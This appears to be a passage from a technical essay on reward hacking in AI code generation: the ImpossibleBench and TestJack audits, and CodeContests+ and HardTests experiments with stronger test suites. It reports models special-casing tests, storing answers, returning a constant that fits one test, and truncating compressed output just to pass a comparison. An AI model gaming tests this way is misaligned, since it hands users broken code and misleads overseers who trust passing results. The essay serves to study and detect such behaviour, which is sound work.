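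A program can also pass an impossible task without storing any test answers. One that prints YES whenever either string ends with the other matches all four altered answers, because aaaa ends with aaa. A pass therefore shows that the program departs from the specification, but someone has to read the code to see whether it special-cases the tests.

*ImpossibleBench* uses tasks whose tests no correct program can pass, so every pass is a false positive and can be detected without a second set of tests. The paper reports that frontier models frequently cheated on these tasks, and that stronger models generally did so more often.

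This bears on the hope that better models will leave special-casing behind. Suppose a model solves a share a of its attempts honestly and cheats in a share g of the rest, and that every cheating program passes while other failures don't. The share of passing programs that cheat is then

**(1 − a)g / (a + (1 − a)g)**

The rate on impossible tasks estimates g, if we assume a model behaves the same way when it merely fails to find a solution. The figures in the next table are invented.

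| Model and problems | Honest success, a | Cheats when stuck, g | Cheating share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, ordinary problems | 20% | 20% | 44% |
| Stronger model, same problems | 80% | 60% | 13% |
| Stronger model, harder problems | 20% | 60% | 71% |

When it can't solve a problem, the stronger model cheats three times as often as the weaker one. But it can solve more problems, so on the same set a smaller share of its passes are false. This advantage disappears when its developers move to harder problems. A model's cheating rate on impossible tasks therefore can't be used to estimate how many of its everyday programs contain stored answers, but a higher rate is a reason for concern about the programs it writes for hard problems.

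The word "cheating" is also open to dispute. When the tests and the description disagree, a programmer may reasonably decide that the tests show what the customer wants, especially if the description is vague. Whether following the tests is wrong depends on the instructions for handling such a conflict. The objection to the word is weaker when a program stores the answer for one input, because no sensible customer would want a function that is right only for that input. Anthropic's list of situations in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet special-cased tests shows that conflicting tests also occur outside benchmarks.

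Neither *ImpossibleBench* nor an audit of finished programs can establish what a test reward contributed to a model's behavior, because evaluators see only the finished model. Establishing that would require comparing it with the same model before the training, or with a version trained on other rewards.

### How to recognise a special-cased program

*TestJack* audits coding benchmarks by using a language model, GPT-5.5, to check programs that have already passed a benchmark's tests. The audit compares literals, which are the numbers and strings written directly in the code, and makes small changes to the input.

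1. It collects the literals, the numbers and strings written directly in the new code, and looks for the same ones in the tests. A shared 0 or empty string is usually harmless. An exact expected output, or a value peculiar to one test, is suspicious.
2. If a condition in the code singles out inputs from the tests, it runs the program on slightly altered ones.
3. It writes a new test for each suspected fault. The reference solution must pass this test and the audited program must fail it.
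4. A second agent, which judges by the task description alone, rejects tests that demand something the description doesn't require.

The correct program for Backspace contains the strings YES and NO, which are both expected outputs, so such matches are only a reason to look closer. The look-up program also contains ababa and aababa, which a program that handles arbitrary strings does not need.

The altered input has to be one that the program gets wrong. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* includes a function that is meant to recognise Woodall numbers but only checks whether the input is 383. Changing the input to 159 exposes the fault, because 159 is also a Woodall number and the function returns False. Changing it to 384 does not, because 384 is not a Woodall number, so False is correct. An auditor with a reference solution can find useful inputs by trying many and keeping those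 on which the two programs disagree.

Literal matching can also miss an answer that fits the tests too closely. *TestJack* describes a library website that needed a function to move readers' notes from one book record to another. If a note already existed at the destination, the function had to keep both notes and count the conflict as a failure. The official test contained one conflict. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a program that reported one failure however many conflicts there were, and the constant 1 is too common in code to look suspicious.

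Tests with two or more conflicts exposed the constant. The audit also showed that the program abandoned the whole operation when it should have moved the notes that had no conflict. But the example in the task description mentioned "one failure", so the model could have misread the description. The auditors therefore judged the program's behaviour and made no claim about the model's intent.

Another passing program was supposed to produce compressed data, but the official test checked only that the result was shorter than an earlier version. The program cut off the end of its valid output, which left a file that nobody could decompress. This resembles jGenProg's patch that returned an unfilled array of the right length. The program contains no stored answer, but a comment in its code, "Just force it to be strictly smaller", shows that the cut was there to satisfy the comparison.

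The auditors applied the method to 4,487 passing programs from five benchmarks, written by models such as Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found that 1,545 programs (34.4%) violated a requirement of their task. The share ranged from 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified to 53.6% on SWE-Marathon, where only 28 programs had passed.

These figures include every kind of violation, not just special-casing. One program, for instance, collected the names of album cover images but never created the database column to store them. Models can also leave out such features because a test-based reward gives no credit for anything the tests don't check. Training on tests may therefore lead to missing features more often than to stored answers, but the audit doesn't show that training caused either.

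Some violations depend on how the task description is read. One description allowed two readings, and all 30 audited programs that had passed the task failed an added test because the reference solution followed a different reading from theirs. The method doesn't count a program as faulty when the description never states the requirement and most of the models that passed the task overlooked it. This protects programs that followed a reasonable reading, but *TestJack* acknowledges that it can also excuse programs that skipped a clear requirement when most models did the same.

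### Whether better tests change the trained model

If weak tests reward wrong programs, training with stronger tests should produce a better model. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tried this by replacing the tests in CodeContests, the dataset built for AlphaCode. One language-model agent writes a program that generates inputs for a problem, including large and tricky ones. A second writes a validator, which rejects inputs that break the problem's rules and tells the first agent what was wrong. A third writes a checker for problems that accept several answers.

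The validators showed that only 67.1% of the 1.18 million old tests that AlphaCode's developers had generated by mutation had valid inputs. Wang and colleagues then ran 1.72 million human submissions, already labelled correct or incorrect, on the old and the new tests for 10,166 problems. For each problem, they measured the share of correct submissions that passed and the share of incorrect ones that failed.

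On more than 4,000 problems, the old tests rejected at least 90% of the wrong submissions but also at least 90% of the correct ones. These problems are similar to those in *ImpossibleBench*, but by accident. If developers showed the model all the tests, a program with stored answers could pass where nearly every correct program failed. If they hid the tests, most groups would contain no passing program, and the model would learn nothing from those groups.

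The new dataset averaged 98 tests per problem, compared with 101 in the old one, but it had almost twice as many problems whose tests were at least 90% accurate on both correct and wrong programs. Even a version with 25 tests per problem did better than the old dataset. Valid, well-chosen inputs evidently mattered more than the number of tests.

Wang and colleagues then trained a 32-billion-parameter model based on Qwen2.5-32B with each set of tests. A program received a reward of +1 if it passed every test and −1 otherwise. They measured the results on LiveCodeBench problems from August 2024 to February 2025, with 15 answers per problem.

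| Tests used as the reward | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 95.8% | 78.6% | 32.9% | 62.2% |
| CodeContests+, verified problems | 96.5% | 81.2% | 34.0% | 63.7% |

The gain was 1.5 percentage points overall and 2.6 on medium problems. Wang and colleagues call this considerable, which seems too strong. They give no range over repeated training runs, so part of the difference could be chance. It is also not quite clear whether both runs used the same problems. They write that they did, but they also describe the new set as a subset chosen for accurate tests and the old one as the original dataset. If the problems differed, leaving out bad ones could explain some of the gain.

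The experiment can't show whether the model special-cased less, because Wang and colleagues measured only how many problems it solved. Accuracy could have improved because fewer wrong programs earned the reward or because more correct programs did. The second explanation is at least as plausible, since the most striking fault of the old tests was that they rejected correct programs.

The 90% threshold also allows false positives. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts and the tests just meet the threshold, 92% of the accepted programs are wrong. The threshold is based on mistakes that human contestants made, and a model under training may make different ones.

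*HARDTESTGEN* compared the tests in its dataset, HardTests, with those in CodeContests and TACO, another collection of coding problems. HardTests covered 47,000 problems in its first version, from 2025, and the comparison used 1,253 problems. Several language models each wrote ten programs per problem, and the researchers checked the tests' verdicts against whether each program was actually correct.

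Precision, the share of accepted programs that are correct, rose by 11.3 percentage points. Recall, the share of correct programs that the tests accept, rose by 17.5 points. The version published in 2026 has 26,600 problems and raised precision by a similar amount, 11.22 points.

The researchers measured precision on samples from fixed models. Precision could fall during training even with the same tests, because training adds passing programs mainly on problems where a larger share of passing programs is wrong.

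*HARDTESTGEN* also reports that models wrote better code after further training with its tests. Like the CodeContests+ result, this is a finding about accuracy, not about how many programs were special-cased. To measure special-casing, the researchers would have had to save programs from before and after training and check them for stored answers.
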